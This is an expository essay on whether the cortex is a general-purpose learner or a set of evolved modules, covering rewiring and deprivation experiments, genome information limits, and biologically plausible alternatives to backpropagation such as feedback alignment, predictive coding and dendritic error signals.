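Modularists can also point to more direct evidence. Damage to one part of the cortex can leave a person unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise other objects. Many young mammals walk within hours of birth. Each function is also found in nearly the same place in different people's brains, and Cannell grants that this seems to favour modules strongly.

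A general-purpose learning system could account for much of the evidence that the cortex is specialised. Damage to tissue that has learned one skill would remove that skill, whether or not the tissue had evolved for it. Newborn animals rely largely on the spinal cord and older parts of the brain to walk, so their walking is weak evidence about the cortex. The layout might be constant because nerve fibres carry signals to the same places in everyone, such as those from the eyes to the visual area. If so, rerouting the fibres from the eyes to another area should make that area process vision.

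### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur's laboratory tested this in ferrets, which are born with very immature brains. Signals from the ears normally reach the auditory cortex through a relay called the auditory thalamus. The researchers cut the relay's usual inputs in newborn ferrets, and fibres from the eyes grew into it instead. The auditory cortex then received visual signals through its ordinary connections from the thalamus.

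In normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle, and neighbouring neurons mostly prefer similar angles. In places the preferred angles are arranged around a point like the blades of a pinwheel. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found all of this in rewired auditory cortex. Its cells were as selective for angle as those in visual cortex and fired at similar average rates, 13.7 and 14.2 spikes per second. The auditory cortex of two normal ferrets did not respond to the same kind of images.

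Rewired auditory cortex only partly reproduced the organisation of normal visual cortex. It had 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex. Its long-range connections were less regular than in visual cortex, though more regular than in normal auditory cortex. These measurements came from only a few animals. The differences could be due to built-in features of auditory cortex or to the abnormal input that the surgery produced.

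Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested what such animals perceive by rewiring only one side of the brain. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the design. Ferrets learned to go left when a light was shown to the normal side and right when they heard a sound. The experimenters then showed a light to the rewired side. The ferrets went left, though they would have gone right if they had experienced the light as a sound.

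The rewired cortex was responsible for this behaviour. As Makin and Krakauer (2023) recount in *Against cortical reorganisation*, the ferrets still responded correctly after the experimenters destroyed the normal visual relay. When the experimenters destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets lost most of their ability to detect the light but could still detect sounds. Using the rewired pathway, ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision. Cannell suggests that crude surgery may explain the poorer vision, but the tissue may also be less suited to vision.

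Makin and Krakauer object that an animal can detect a light without using cells that prefer particular angles, so the behavioural test does not show that the new map was useful. They also point out that primary auditory and visual cortex already have similar architectures, and quote a suggestion by Sur's own team that primary sensory areas perform "similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". Nobody knows whether the same surgery would work with prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and has a different structure.

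That suggestion seems to support Mountcastle, because a general-purpose module would not need to change its basic operation to handle a new sense. The ferret experiments are therefore good evidence that at least two sensory areas share a method, but they don't show whether areas for language or planning use it too.

### Cortex that loses its usual input

In people who are blind from birth, visual cortex receives little or no input from the eyes. Scans in the 1990s showed that it becomes active when blind people read Braille. In a later experiment, disrupting activity at the back of the brain with magnetic pulses doubled the readers' errors. Some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. According to Cannell, scans show that they process the echoes mainly in "visual" cortex. Cannell argues that they must have learned this skill, because it requires precisely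 timed coordination between hearing and movement.

Makin and Krakauer accept that these changes happen but deny that the cortex reorganises. They count an area as reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it could not perform before, and thereby affects behaviour. They argue that most changes increase a capacity the area already had.

They illustrate this with an experiment on mice, whose cortex has a separate patch for each whisker. When researchers destroyed one patch, neighbouring cells did not start responding to its whisker. Some of these cells had already responded to that whisker, and their responses grew stronger if the researchers plucked the other whiskers so that the mouse had to use it.

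Blind people may be a similar case. In their visual cortex, the clearest responses to touch and sound are in higher areas, several of which also respond to touch and sound in sighted people. Sighted people who learn Braille by touch activate an area that normally handles printed words. In blind people, an area that normally responds to the sight of bodies responds when they feel a model of a hand. The results from magnetic pulses are also hard to interpret. The pulses disrupted reading more than pulses aimed at the touch area for the reading hand did, but their effects can spread through the brain.

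Experiments on deaf cats provide stronger evidence, because the experimenters could switch areas off by cooling them. In one experiment, three cats deaf from birth located lights at the edge of their vision better than three hearing cats did. They lost this advantage when the experimenters cooled an area that cats normally use to locate sounds. Cooling primary auditory cortex had no effect on their vision. So the area still seemed to be used for locating things, but by sight instead of sound.

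This is a problem for the view that every patch of cortex can learn every task, but it doesn't show that evolution built a special procedure for locating things. The area was presumably still connected to circuits that turn the head and eyes, and a general-purpose learner with those connections might also learn to locate things. Mountcastle's principle concerns all of an area's connections, and deafness removes only some of them.

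Sensory substitution, in which one sense carries information that normally comes through another, tests what the brain as a whole can learn. Cannell notes that blind people can learn to see in a primitive way using a camera that controls a grid of electrodes on the tongue. Evolution cannot have prepared the tongue for camera images, so the learner has to interpret a new code, but does so using an evolved ability to sense where things touch the body.

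Children born with dense cataracts can see to some extent immediately after surgeons remove the cataracts, even when the children are as old as 12. Makin and Krakauer report that these children even experience the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make two equal bars seem unequal. If other functions had taken over the children's visual cortex, restoring their sight should have achieved little. Some light may have passed through the cataracts and helped the visual system develop, but the result is still hard to explain if visual cortex starts out with no preparation for vision.

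### Damage that does not heal

Makin and Krakauer note that children who have a stroke around the time of birth often recover poorly, and most have lifelong disabilities. If areas of the cortex were interchangeable, healthy tissue should be able to take over, because the damage happens before the child has learned much. Language can be an exception, as some children with damage to the left hemisphere develop normal language using the matching areas on the right. But the right hemisphere already helps process language in most people, so this looks more like strengthening an existing ability than gaining a new one.

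These strokes often destroy long-range connections as well as cortex. Healthy tissue might have a suitable learning method but be unable to receive the right signals or send its results to the right places. Poor recovery is therefore better evidence against the claim that cortical areas are interchangeable than against the claim that they share a learning method.

Adult cortex may be even less flexible. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults before and after they lost an arm, following one of them for five years. After the amputation, the participants tried to move the fingers of the missing hand. A program trained on each person's finger activity from before the amputation could still identify which finger they were trying to move at their last scan, with 90%, 67% and 89% accuracy. The neighboring lip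 area did not take over the hand area.

These results contradict earlier reports of large-scale remapping, which had mostly compared amputees with other people. They are less relevant to how the cortex first acquires its functions, because the participants were adults and the hand area was probably still receiving signals from elsewhere in the brain whenever they tried to move.

### Faces and learned modules

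Face recognition is a plausible candidate for an evolved module, since our ancestors needed to tell individuals apart and other primates recognise faces too. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes an experiment in which macaque monkeys spent their first year without seeing a face. The monkeys could see their carers' hands and bodies, but masks covered the carers' faces and dividers hid the other monkeys. Scans showed that the monkeys had no face areas, but had areas for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places. When they later saw faces, their face-selective regions never became as strong as those of normally raised monkeys.

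Monkeys also have no face areas at birth. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* scanned four infants repeatedly as the areas emerged, two of them from the age of ten days to more than two years.

But something about faces is innate. *Face processing in animal models* reviews experiments in which Japanese macaques that had seen no faces for several months still preferred to look at faces, both monkey and human. After seeing faces of only one species, they came to prefer faces of that species. This suggests that monkeys are born with a rough template that draws their attention to faces, and that the cortex then learns to recognise faces from the ones they see.

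Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained a standard image-recognition network only on pictures without faces. The network still developed a group of face-selective units, and it could tell faces apart about as well as a network trained with faces, although its units were less specialised. A general learner can apparently acquire some selectivity for faces from other objects, so even if the deprived monkeys had developed face areas, that would not have shown that the areas were innate.

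Barrett (2013) argues in *A Hierarchical Model of the Evolution of Human Brain Specializations* that a module can be an evolutionary adaptation and still be learned. Evolution may have shaped a procedure that builds a module only when given suitable input. For example, a region that receives two kinds of signal might split in two, with each half specialising in one. Similarly, people might have an adaptation for learning language that produces knowledge of French in one child and Quechua in another.

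This reply makes evolved modularity compatible with the monkey results, but it also makes the theory harder to test. A universal learner can also develop specialised parts, as the artificial network did, so the two theories differ over whether natural selection favoured a special procedure for faces. Barrett acknowledges that this is much harder to find out than whether a face area exists, and suggests looking at related species and at how well the details of a mechanism fit its supposed purpose.

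Reading shows that a brain area can be specialised for a task, and be in a consistent place, without having evolved for that task. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, and until recently most people could not read. Yet literate adults have an area that responds strongly to written words, in nearly the same place from person to person. This could happen if the cortex is a general learner with fixed connections, or if reading uses an older module for recognising shapes.

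### Skills that evolution never saw

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and former physicist, argues for a general learner from the fact that people can learn rocket engineering. Byrnes's argument has roughly these steps:

1. People can learn rocket engineering.
2. Our ancestors did nothing like it, unless "like" is so broad that making tools and tracking animals count.
3. What these activities have in common is very general. Patterns recur, things consist of other things, and related events tend to be close together in space and time.
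4. The method that learns rocket engineering must therefore manage with very general assumptions.
5. A method that makes only such assumptions is unlikely to be extremely intricate, even though the knowledge it produces may be.

In the interview with Patel, Sutskever compares old skills with new ones. Evolution may have helped people a great deal with skills that mattered to their ancestors for millions of years, and he thinks this is plausible for vision, hearing and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but even a five-year-old can recognise cars well enough to drive. People are also good at mathematics and coding, which are too recent for such help, so Sutskever thinks people may "have just better machine learning, period".

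The most doubtful step is inferring a general learning method from people's ability to learn new skills. Pinker argues that people extend old faculties to new subjects by metaphor and combination. A rocket engineer might use language and evolved senses of number and of how objects move. Byrnes replies that if making tools prepares us for rocketry, the preparation must be very broad. But intuitions about solid objects could help with both, and they are much narrower than an expectation that patterns recur.

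People can learn new subjects that contradict their intuitions. Everyday experience suggests that moving things stop unless something pushes them, which is wrong for a spacecraft, and quantum mechanics is even less intuitive. To learn these subjects, people must be able to build and use models that conflict with whatever evolution may have provided. Some part of the brain must therefore learn in a fairly general way, though it might not be the whole cortex.

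The choice of examples also biases the argument. People developed mathematics and programming languages in forms that people could learn, and teachers have spent generations finding better ways to explain them. Subjects that no human brain can learn never become human skills, so we don't notice them. The argument shows that people can learn skills far beyond those of their ancestors, but not that they can learn every possible skill.

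Skills that are new in human history are also harder for most people to learn than old ones. Children learn to speak without lessons, but need years of schooling to learn algebra. We would expect this difference if evolution helps with speech, while people learn algebra by a more general method, largely without that help. The difference supports Sutskever's distinction, but also suggests that human learning as a whole depends on more than the general method.

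Even if people learn mathematics by a general method, the method might not be simple. It could need several memory systems and complicated rules for deciding what to learn next, none of them specific to any subject. The success of artificial networks is some evidence that it need not be very complicated. Sutskever's interviewer, Patel, said in 2025 that AI models were already better than the average person at mathematics and coding. Those models had no evolved module for either, but they had seen far more examples than any person, so their success does not explain how people learn such skills from so few.

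### What fits in the genome

The human genome seems far too small to describe a brain. It has about 3 billion letters, each of four possible kinds, so each letter carries at most two bits and the whole genome at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes, in the interview with Marblestone, comes from storing each letter as a whole byte.) Even one bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, enough to record only whether it is strong or weak, would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the capacity of the genome.

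A list of connections would be larger still. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so naming the target of each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 600,000 genomes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this calculation in 2019 and concluded that the genome must contain rules for wiring a brain rather than a list of its connections. For example, one rule might be that cells of one type connect to nearby cells of another type.

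The genome of an animal with a very small brain has room to specify every connection. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Listing the target neuron of each synapse would take about 8 kilobytes, while the worm's genome can hold about 25 megabytes.

Zador argued from the human numbers that animals owe much of their behaviour to innate wiring, which evolution has to compress into rules short enough for the genome. Such compression may also favour rules that work in many situations. People often infer from the same numbers that the brain must instead start out nearly blank and learn almost everything by a general method.

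Zador's caution is justified, because short instructions can produce elaborate structures. The same 750 megabytes also guide the growth of the heart, the eyes and trillions of cells in suitable places, without any learning. Cannell notes that the primary visual cortex has about 200 million neurons, but that a simple repeated pattern could produce most of it. The genome's size limits only detail that has no shorter description. The genome could therefore specify a general procedure for recognising faces, although a person's memory of a thousand particular faces must come from experience.

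The limit also leaves plenty of room for modules. If only 1% of the genome were available for specialised learning programs, that would be 7.5 megabytes, enough for a hundred programs of 75 kilobytes, each the size of about 12,000 words of English text. We do not know how much of the genome evolution could use in this way, since much of it serves the basic needs of cells or has no known function. But the limit doesn't rule out Cosmides and Tooby's theory.

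Comparisons between species may be more informative. Marblestone told Patel that only a tiny number of genes account for the differences between people and chimpanzees. He compared making a larger cortex to adding layers to an artificial network, which takes hardly any more code. People's distinctive abilities are therefore less likely to depend on many elaborate new modules, though small genetic changes can have large effects.

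### A general learner with innate teachers

Byrnes proposes that the brain has a "Learning Subsystem" and a "Steering Subsystem", an idea Marblestone also finds promising. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex and starts with little specific knowledge. The Steering Subsystem includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, older regions beneath the cortex. It contains innate reactions and produces the reward and error signals that train the rest of the brain.

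Marblestone explained to Patel how this might produce a fear of spiders. An older visual area called the superior colliculus detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body, and the animal flinches. The flinch acts as a punishment, so the animal learns to avoid whatever led to it. Cells in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, learn to predict the flinch from signals that come shortly before it. Some of those signals come from the cortex, which has learned to represent spiders in many forms, including the word "spider". A person can then become afraid on hearing "there's a spider on your back", even though knowledge of English isn't innate.

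This scheme answers Cosmides and Tooby's objection that a general learner would not know what was good for it, because the standards are innate and the brain learns how to meet them. It also fits the experiments on faces. The superior colliculus seems to have an innate ability to detect faces, which could direct a newborn monkey's gaze towards them, giving its cortex the examples it needs. A monkey that never sees a face would still prefer to look at faces, but would not develop the cortical areas that respond to them.

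Marblestone suspects that the innate error signals differ between areas and stages of development. If so, two patches of cortex could use the same learning method and still acquire different skills. Encoding the signals might take little space in the genome. Patel suggested that each could be as short as a line of computer code, so a thousand of them would make a short program.

Catalogues of brain cells provide some evidence for this division. Researchers including Fei Chen and Evan Macosko have sorted cells from across the mouse brain into types by which genes are active in them. Marblestone said they found many more types, and stranger ones, in the regions Byrnes assigns to the Steering Subsystem than in the cortex. This makes sense if those older regions contain innate circuits. To connect correctly without learning, two neurons need molecules that let them recognise each other, and cells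 with different molecules count as different types. A general learning system can use many copies of a few types, because experience adjusts the connections.

The catalogues do not show how the cells connect or what they do, as Marblestone acknowledged. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, and might need many cell types for these jobs even if they never trained the cortex. The evidence that these regions contain innate circuits is therefore stronger than the evidence that those circuits train the cortex.

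Sutskever told Patel about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thought that emotions might be part of how people judge whether they are doing well, and that evolution might have built them in. One patient is weak evidence, especially since the damage may have affected more than emotion, but the case fits the idea that a capable general learner still needs innate signals of what matters.

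## Can changes at synapses account for learning?

An innate signal can mark an outcome as good or bad, but it doesn't identify which of the brain's 100 trillion synapses helped cause it. Working out which connections to change, and in which direction, is the credit-assignment problem. Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation, which passes error signals backwards through the layers. Most neuroscientists think brains learn mainly by changing synapses, but they disagree about how a synapse gets the information it needs. A minority argue that important memories are stored inside cells.

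### One step of backpropagation

Suppose three units form a chain, A to B to C. A has an activity of 1. The weight from A to B is 0.5, so B's activity is 0.5. The weight from B to C is 2, so C's activity, the output, is 1. The correct output is 2, so the error is 1.

1. The weight from B to C affects the output in proportion to B's activity, so its change is C's error times B's activity: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
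2. B's share of the error is C's error times the weight between them: 1 × 2 = 2.
3. The change for the weight from A to B is B's error times A's activity: 2 × 1 = 2.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights rise to 0.7 and 2.05. The output becomes 1.435, and the error falls from 1 to 0.565. Large networks use the same arithmetic, except that each unit adds up the errors from all the units it feeds and scales the sum by how steeply its output changes with its input. A backward pass takes about twice as much computing as a forward one, even with billions of weights.

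### Why the cortex cannot do this literally

Step 2 uses the weight from B to C in the reverse direction. Ordinary synapses carry signals one way, so the brain would need separate backward connections with the same strengths as the forward ones. Biologists know of no mechanism that copies a strength from one synapse to another. This is called the weight transport problem.

Timing is another difficulty. In *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) point out that errors become available only after activity has passed through the whole network, and by then new sensory input may have arrived. A computer avoids this by running the forward and backward passes in separate phases and storing the activity from the first until the second is finished, but the cortex has no obvious way to hold off new input in the meantime.

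An error also needs a sign to show whether a neuron was too active or not active enough, but a neuron's firing rate cannot be negative. The brain could use separate cells for positive and negative errors, or treat a normal firing rate as zero error. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* reports simulations in which variability in the error cells easily disrupted learning because it flipped the signs of errors, while getting only the size of an error wrong did much less harm.

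### Random backward weights

Feedback alignment avoids weight transport by sending errors back through fixed random weights. In the chain, if the backward weight from C to B is −0.3 instead of 2, B's error is −0.3, so the weight from A to B falls when it should rise, and the output gets worse. But once that weight drops below zero, B's activity is negative, which makes the weight from B to C fall too. Eventually both weights are negative, so their product is positive. If the steps are small, the weights settle at about −1.5 and −1.33, which give the correct output of 2. The forward weight from B to C now has the same sign as the random backward one.

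Something similar happens in larger networks. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), the forward weights become partly aligned with the random ones, so the weight changes tend to reduce the error even though they differ from those backpropagation would make.

The method works well on small images but is far less accurate than backpropagation on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) surveys variants that do better. In one, the backward weights share only the signs of the forward weights, and accuracy comes within a few percent of backpropagation's. Another, Weight Mirror, learns backward weights that match the forward ones and is nearly as accurate as backpropagation. These results suggest that the brain would need some way to learn approximate copies of its forward weights, but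 not exact ones.

### Letting the network settle

In predictive coding, each unit has a prediction of its own activity, and the network settles into a state where the prediction errors are small. To train the chain, we can hold A at 1 and C at the correct answer, 2. The prediction for B is then 0.5, but the prediction for C is correct only if B is 1. The sum of the squared errors is smallest when B is 0.9, which leaves an error of 0.4 at B and 0.2 at C. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end, which is 0.4 for the weight from A to B and 0.18 for the weight from B to C.

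In basic predictive coding, each weight is adjusted using only information from its own two ends. However, B can settle at the right value only if C's error reaches it multiplied by the forward weight, so the method still needs symmetric connections.

Equilibrium propagation is a more general way to train networks that settle into a stable state. The network first settles with only the input fixed. A small nudge then moves the output towards the correct answer, and the network settles again. Each connection changes according to the difference in its local activity between the two states. As the nudge gets smaller, this difference, divided by the size of the nudge, approaches the change that backpropagation would make. The network needs no separate circuit for errors, but its input has to stay fixed while it settles.

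Until recently, neither method had worked on full-size ImageNet. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a 10-layer network whose top five guesses missed the right category for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.20% for backpropagation. They nudged the output once towards the answer and once away from it, which makes the estimate more accurate. A version with a single nudge in a random direction did nearly as well, at 14.02%. In *μPC*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) trained predictive coding networks of up to 128 layers, though only on simple tasks.

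Prospective configuration is a theory that Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and others published in 2024. In this theory, neurons first settle into the activity they should have after learning, and then the weights change to make that activity more likely. In backpropagation, the weights change first and activity changes as a result. Prospective configuration happens naturally in predictive coding when the correct answer strongly affects the network.

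The chain illustrates a possible advantage of predictive coding. With a learning rate of 1, backpropagation raises both weights to 2.5, and the output rises to 6.25, far past the target of 2. Predictive coding changes the weights to 0.9 and 2.18, which gives an output of 1.96, because B had already settled near a suitable value. Backpropagation also works here with a smaller learning rate, but an animal that must learn from one event may need to make large changes without overshooting.

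Song and colleagues used the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. If an injured ear leaves the bear unable to hear the water, backpropagation can weaken shared connections and so reduce its expectation of salmon. Prospective configuration adjusts other weights at the same time to protect the correct expectation. In Song and colleagues' simulations, prospective configuration learned better than backpropagation when examples arrived one at a time, when data was scarce and when tasks changed. Those networks were small, and the ImageNet result doesn't show that the advantage holds in larger ones, because Kerjan and colleagues used tiny nudges, for which equilibrium propagation makes almost the same changes as backpropagation.

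The forward-forward method, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, has no backward pass. Each layer learns to score real data high and false data low. The table gives the share of ImageNet test images for which each network's first guess was wrong.

| Learning rule | Error with this rule | Error with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror, 50 layers | 23.4% | 22.9% |
| Equilibrium propagation in a predictive coding network, 10 layers | 33.8% | 32.4% |
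| Forward-forward | 73.8% | 23.8%, in a standard 50-layer network |

The most successful rules in the table still send some kind of error backwards. Al Mubasher and Awad found no rule that matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or in a large language model without doing so. This is partly because today's chips suit backpropagation, so researchers have spent far more effort on improving it.

All these methods run on ordinary computers, so none requires an exotic property of neurons. They address a limitation of brains, since neurons apparently cannot easily copy weights or store past activity the way chips can. Marblestone told Patel that the brain might learn to predict using "crappy versions of backprop" through a few layers. If so, the brain's advantage over machines would have to come from something else, such as better training signals.

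### Errors in dendrites

Pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex, have two main groups of dendrites. The group near the cell body mostly receives signals from the senses or lower areas, while the other, a tuft near the brain's surface, receives many signals from higher areas. A neuron could therefore hold an error in its tuft while its cell body continues to process input, which would remove the need for separate phases.

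João Sacramento and colleagues proposed a mechanism for this in 2018:

1. A higher area sends its activity to the tufts of neurons in a lower area.
2. Nearby inhibitory neurons learn to predict that activity and cancel its effect.
3. When feedback about the correct answer changes the higher area's activity, the cancellation is no longer exact. The voltage left over in each tuft acts as an error for that neuron.
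4. The error shifts the neuron's activity slightly, and its input synapses change to make the shift permanent.

This worked in a three-area network that recognised handwritten digits, but nobody has shown that it scales to many areas. It also requires inhibitory neurons to match the activity they cancel more closely than seems realistic. Other models use separate neurons to carry errors from area to area, which allows a looser match but makes the signs of the errors vulnerable to noise.

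Neurons might also send two messages along the same fibre. In a scheme called Burstprop, the number of spiking events represents a neuron's ordinary activity, while the fraction that are rapid bursts represents its error. Forward synapses weaken with rapid use, so a burst has about the same effect as a single spike. Backward synapses strengthen with rapid use, so they pass on little except bursts. Real synapses have both properties. But the version with realistic spikes has learned only small tasks, such as detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. Researchers had to replace the spikes with smoothly varying rates to classify images.

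Von Hünerbein and colleagues argue that separate dendritic compartments are necessary for learning that is powerful, uses only information available at each synapse, and has no separate phases. A simple synapse detects only the activity on its two sides. Chemicals such as dopamine can also signal whether things are going well, but they spread slowly and reach many neurons at once. A synapse needs a signal that is as fast as neural activity and specific to its own neuron. The natural place for that signal is a part of the neuron partly isolated from the cell body.

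"Necessary" is too strong for this evidence. The paper acknowledges that a neuron might separate the two signals in other ways, such as using calcium levels for one of them, or fast electrical changes for one and slow changes for the other. Nobody has yet shown that these alternatives can train deep networks, but that doesn't rule them out. Even if brains need compartments, a program can store a prediction and an error as two numbers. The paper notes that chips can also have negative firing rates and several outputs per neuron, which would make the job easier.

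### The search for error signals in living cortex

Error signals are hard to recognise in a living brain because researchers usually don't know how each neuron affects an animal's success. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing the effects themselves. They connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in half of the neurons turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle, and activity in the other half turned it away. Over two weeks, six mice learned to turn the pattern towards the rewarded angle.

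The experimenters measured calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, in the tuft and in the dendrite near the cell body. They then compared each tuft signal with the size predicted from activity near the cell body. When the pattern was moving towards the target, tuft signals were relatively large in the neurons that helped and relatively small in those that hindered. When the pattern was moving away, this reversed. All six mice showed this opposition between the two groups of neurons, which a single reward signal sent equally to every neuron could not explain. Mark Harnett, who led the research, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that learning from such a shared signal works but is inefficient.

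The experimenters also used light to activate inhibitory cells that suppress the tufts. The opposite signals disappeared, and these mice didn't learn the task normally. But the treatment also reduced the neurons' overall activity, so it doesn't prove that the error signals were necessary. Unlike the errors in standard backpropagation, the signals reflected whether the error was growing or shrinking rather than its size. They were also weak. A program that used them to predict success before the end of a trial was right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The signals may also have affected the neurons' immediate activity without changing any synapses.

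*Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (Scheib, Newman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a more natural skill. Mice learned to lick one of two spouts after a sound, and the experimenters then moved the spouts. Some tufts became strongly active when a mouse missed and corrected itself, but not when it missed and gave up. The activity peaked about 0.2 seconds after the corrective lick touched the spout, which is too late to have caused the lick but well timed to change synapses. The experimenters did not test whether the signals caused learning. *Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks* (Gable, Newman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the increase in synaptic input accompanying a tuft's electrical spikes was highly specific to that dendrite, as a targeted error signal would require.

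Daie, Aitken and colleagues looked for the resulting changes in connections in *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (2026). Mice could bring a water spout closer by activating one neuron that the experimenters had chosen. Within 40 trials, that neuron's response more than doubled, while most of its neighbours changed little. Before and after learning, the experimenters used light to stimulate groups of ten neurons and measured how others responded. Pairs that had become more active together during the task tended to affect each other more strongly afterwards. The correlation was only about 0.06, but with some 82,000 pairs it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

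This supports the view that rapid learning changes connections within the cortex, although the stimulation also measures indirect effects through other cells. The strongest changes involved neurons that were active before a trial began. The experimenters could not tell whether precise error signals had selected these neurons or their connections were just easier to change.

### Learning a place in one pass

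A brain can also assign credit with less precise signals if synapses keep a record of their recent activity. *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* describes a model of a songbird's brain in which a synapse becomes eligible for change if one input marks a moment in the song and another, about 15 milliseconds later, reflects a random variation in how the bird sings. If the variation improves the song, dopamine then reaches many synapses but strengthens only the eligible ones.

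Behavioural timescale plasticity uses a longer record and can store information after a single event. In 2017, Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues described it in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory of places and events. Its "place cells" fire when an animal is in a particular location. As mice ran on a treadmill, they triggered a plateau potential, a long-lasting voltage change, in a cell that had no preferred place. One plateau was sometimes enough to make the cell fire on the next lap near the location where the plateau had occurred.

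The process has roughly three steps. Each active synapse leaves a chemical trace that fades over a few seconds. A plateau potential sends a signal through the cell's dendrites. The cell then strengthens synapses whose traces overlap with that signal, including some that become active shortly after the plateau. It may also weaken synapses that were already strong.

Older models of synaptic change usually require two neurons to fire within tens of milliseconds of each other. A mouse running at 20 centimetres per second covers only 4 millimetres in 20 milliseconds, but 40 centimetres in two seconds. The longer window lets the cell learn a stretch of the track, including the approach to the place where the plateau occurred.

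This is a good explanation of how a brain can remember a place without hundreds of repetitions. It doesn't explain what determines which cells have plateaus and when, although later experiments suggest that signals from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex help direct them. Most of the evidence comes from the hippocampus, so it is less clear how much learning in the rest of the cortex works this way.

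A program can copy the process by giving each synapse one extra number that fades with time. At one byte each, the numbers for 100 trillion synapses would need 100 terabytes. In 2025, Yujie Wu and Wolfgang Maass published a simplified model that stores patterns in one pass using synapses with only two possible strengths.

### Gallistel's case for memory inside cells

The psychologist Randy Gallistel argues that synapses are the wrong kind of thing to store many of an animal's memories. A desert ant searches for food along a winding path and then runs almost straight home. To do this, it must keep a running total of how far it has gone in each direction. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), Gallistel and Adam King argue that such calculations need a memory that can store a number and supply it for later use, as a computer's memory does.

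A synapse's strength seems unsuitable for storing the interval between two events, because many different histories can produce the same strength. Ten closely timed pairings of a light and a puff of air might strengthen a synapse as much as twenty loosely timed ones, so nothing could recover the interval from the strength alone. Yet animals remember intervals. Gallistel suggests that neurons store such numbers in molecules, perhaps ones like RNA or DNA, which cells already use to store information compactly.

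This argument works against a model in which one synapse has to store one remembered quantity, but it is much weaker against models that use groups of synapses. Eight synapses that can each be strong or weak have 256 possible combinations, enough to store a whole number from 0 to 255, provided the brain has circuits that can write and read the code. Artificial networks store facts, dates and long passages of text in their weights, and trained networks can keep track of position much as the ant does. The ant may not need to change its synapses during a journey, since ongoing activity in a circuit could hold its running total. Gallistel can fairly reply that no such code has been found in real synapses, though the same is true of molecules.

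### A cell that learns when to pause

The best evidence for memory inside individual neurons comes from Purkinje cells in the cerebellum, which appear to store the delay between a signal and a puff of air to the eye. These cells normally fire steadily and hold back the blink, but after training they pause shortly before the blink.

The standard explanation is that different input fibres become active at different times after the signal, and the Purkinje cell weakens the synapses that are active just before the puff. In 2014, Fredrik Johansson and colleagues tested this in ferrets by electrically stimulating the input fibres, so that the fibres carried no pattern that could mark the passage of time. They stimulated another fibre, which normally signals the puff, after a fixed delay of 150 to 300 milliseconds. The Purkinje cells still learned to pause at about the right time, even when a drug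 blocked the nearby inhibitory cells that might have provided the timing.

In later experiments, the same laboratory found that some cells could learn two pauses, one for each of two delays, and that blocking a particular receptor removed the learned pause. Something in the cell therefore probably measures and stores the delay. But the receptor sits at synapses, so the delay might be stored by chemical machinery at or near the synapses rather than by molecules deep in the cell. The experiments also involved fairly few cells and delays of less than a second, and they don't show that neurons use similar machinery to store facts or places.

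### RNA and single-celled learners

In 2018, David Glanzman's laboratory reported that it had transferred a simple memory between sea slugs of the genus *Aplysia*. The experimenters gave some slugs electric shocks, after which a light touch made them withdraw a breathing tube for about 50 seconds instead of one. They then injected RNA from the nervous systems of shocked slugs into seven untrained ones, which withdrew the tube for about 40 seconds. RNA from unshocked slugs did not have this effect, and neither did RNA from shocked slugs when the experimenters blocked a process that attaches chemical marks to DNA.

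The result suggests that RNA can trigger a lasting change in how neurons respond. It is much weaker evidence that RNA encodes the content of memories. The slugs had only become more sensitive, and a substance that made their sensory neurons more excitable could produce that effect without carrying any information about the shocks. A convincing transfer would involve a specific association, such as a fear of one smell but not another.

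Single-celled organisms have no synapses, so if they learn, they must store what they learn in some other way. Slime moulds, which are huge single cells, gradually stop avoiding harmless bitter substances they must cross to reach food. In the 1950s, Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire into dishes of *Paramecium*, sometimes with bacteria on it for food. The cells later gathered around the wire even when it was clean. Critics argued that leftover bacteria in the water had attracted them. In 2021, Samuel Gershman, Gallistel and others reviewed the dispute and concluded that Gelber's results deserve new experiments.

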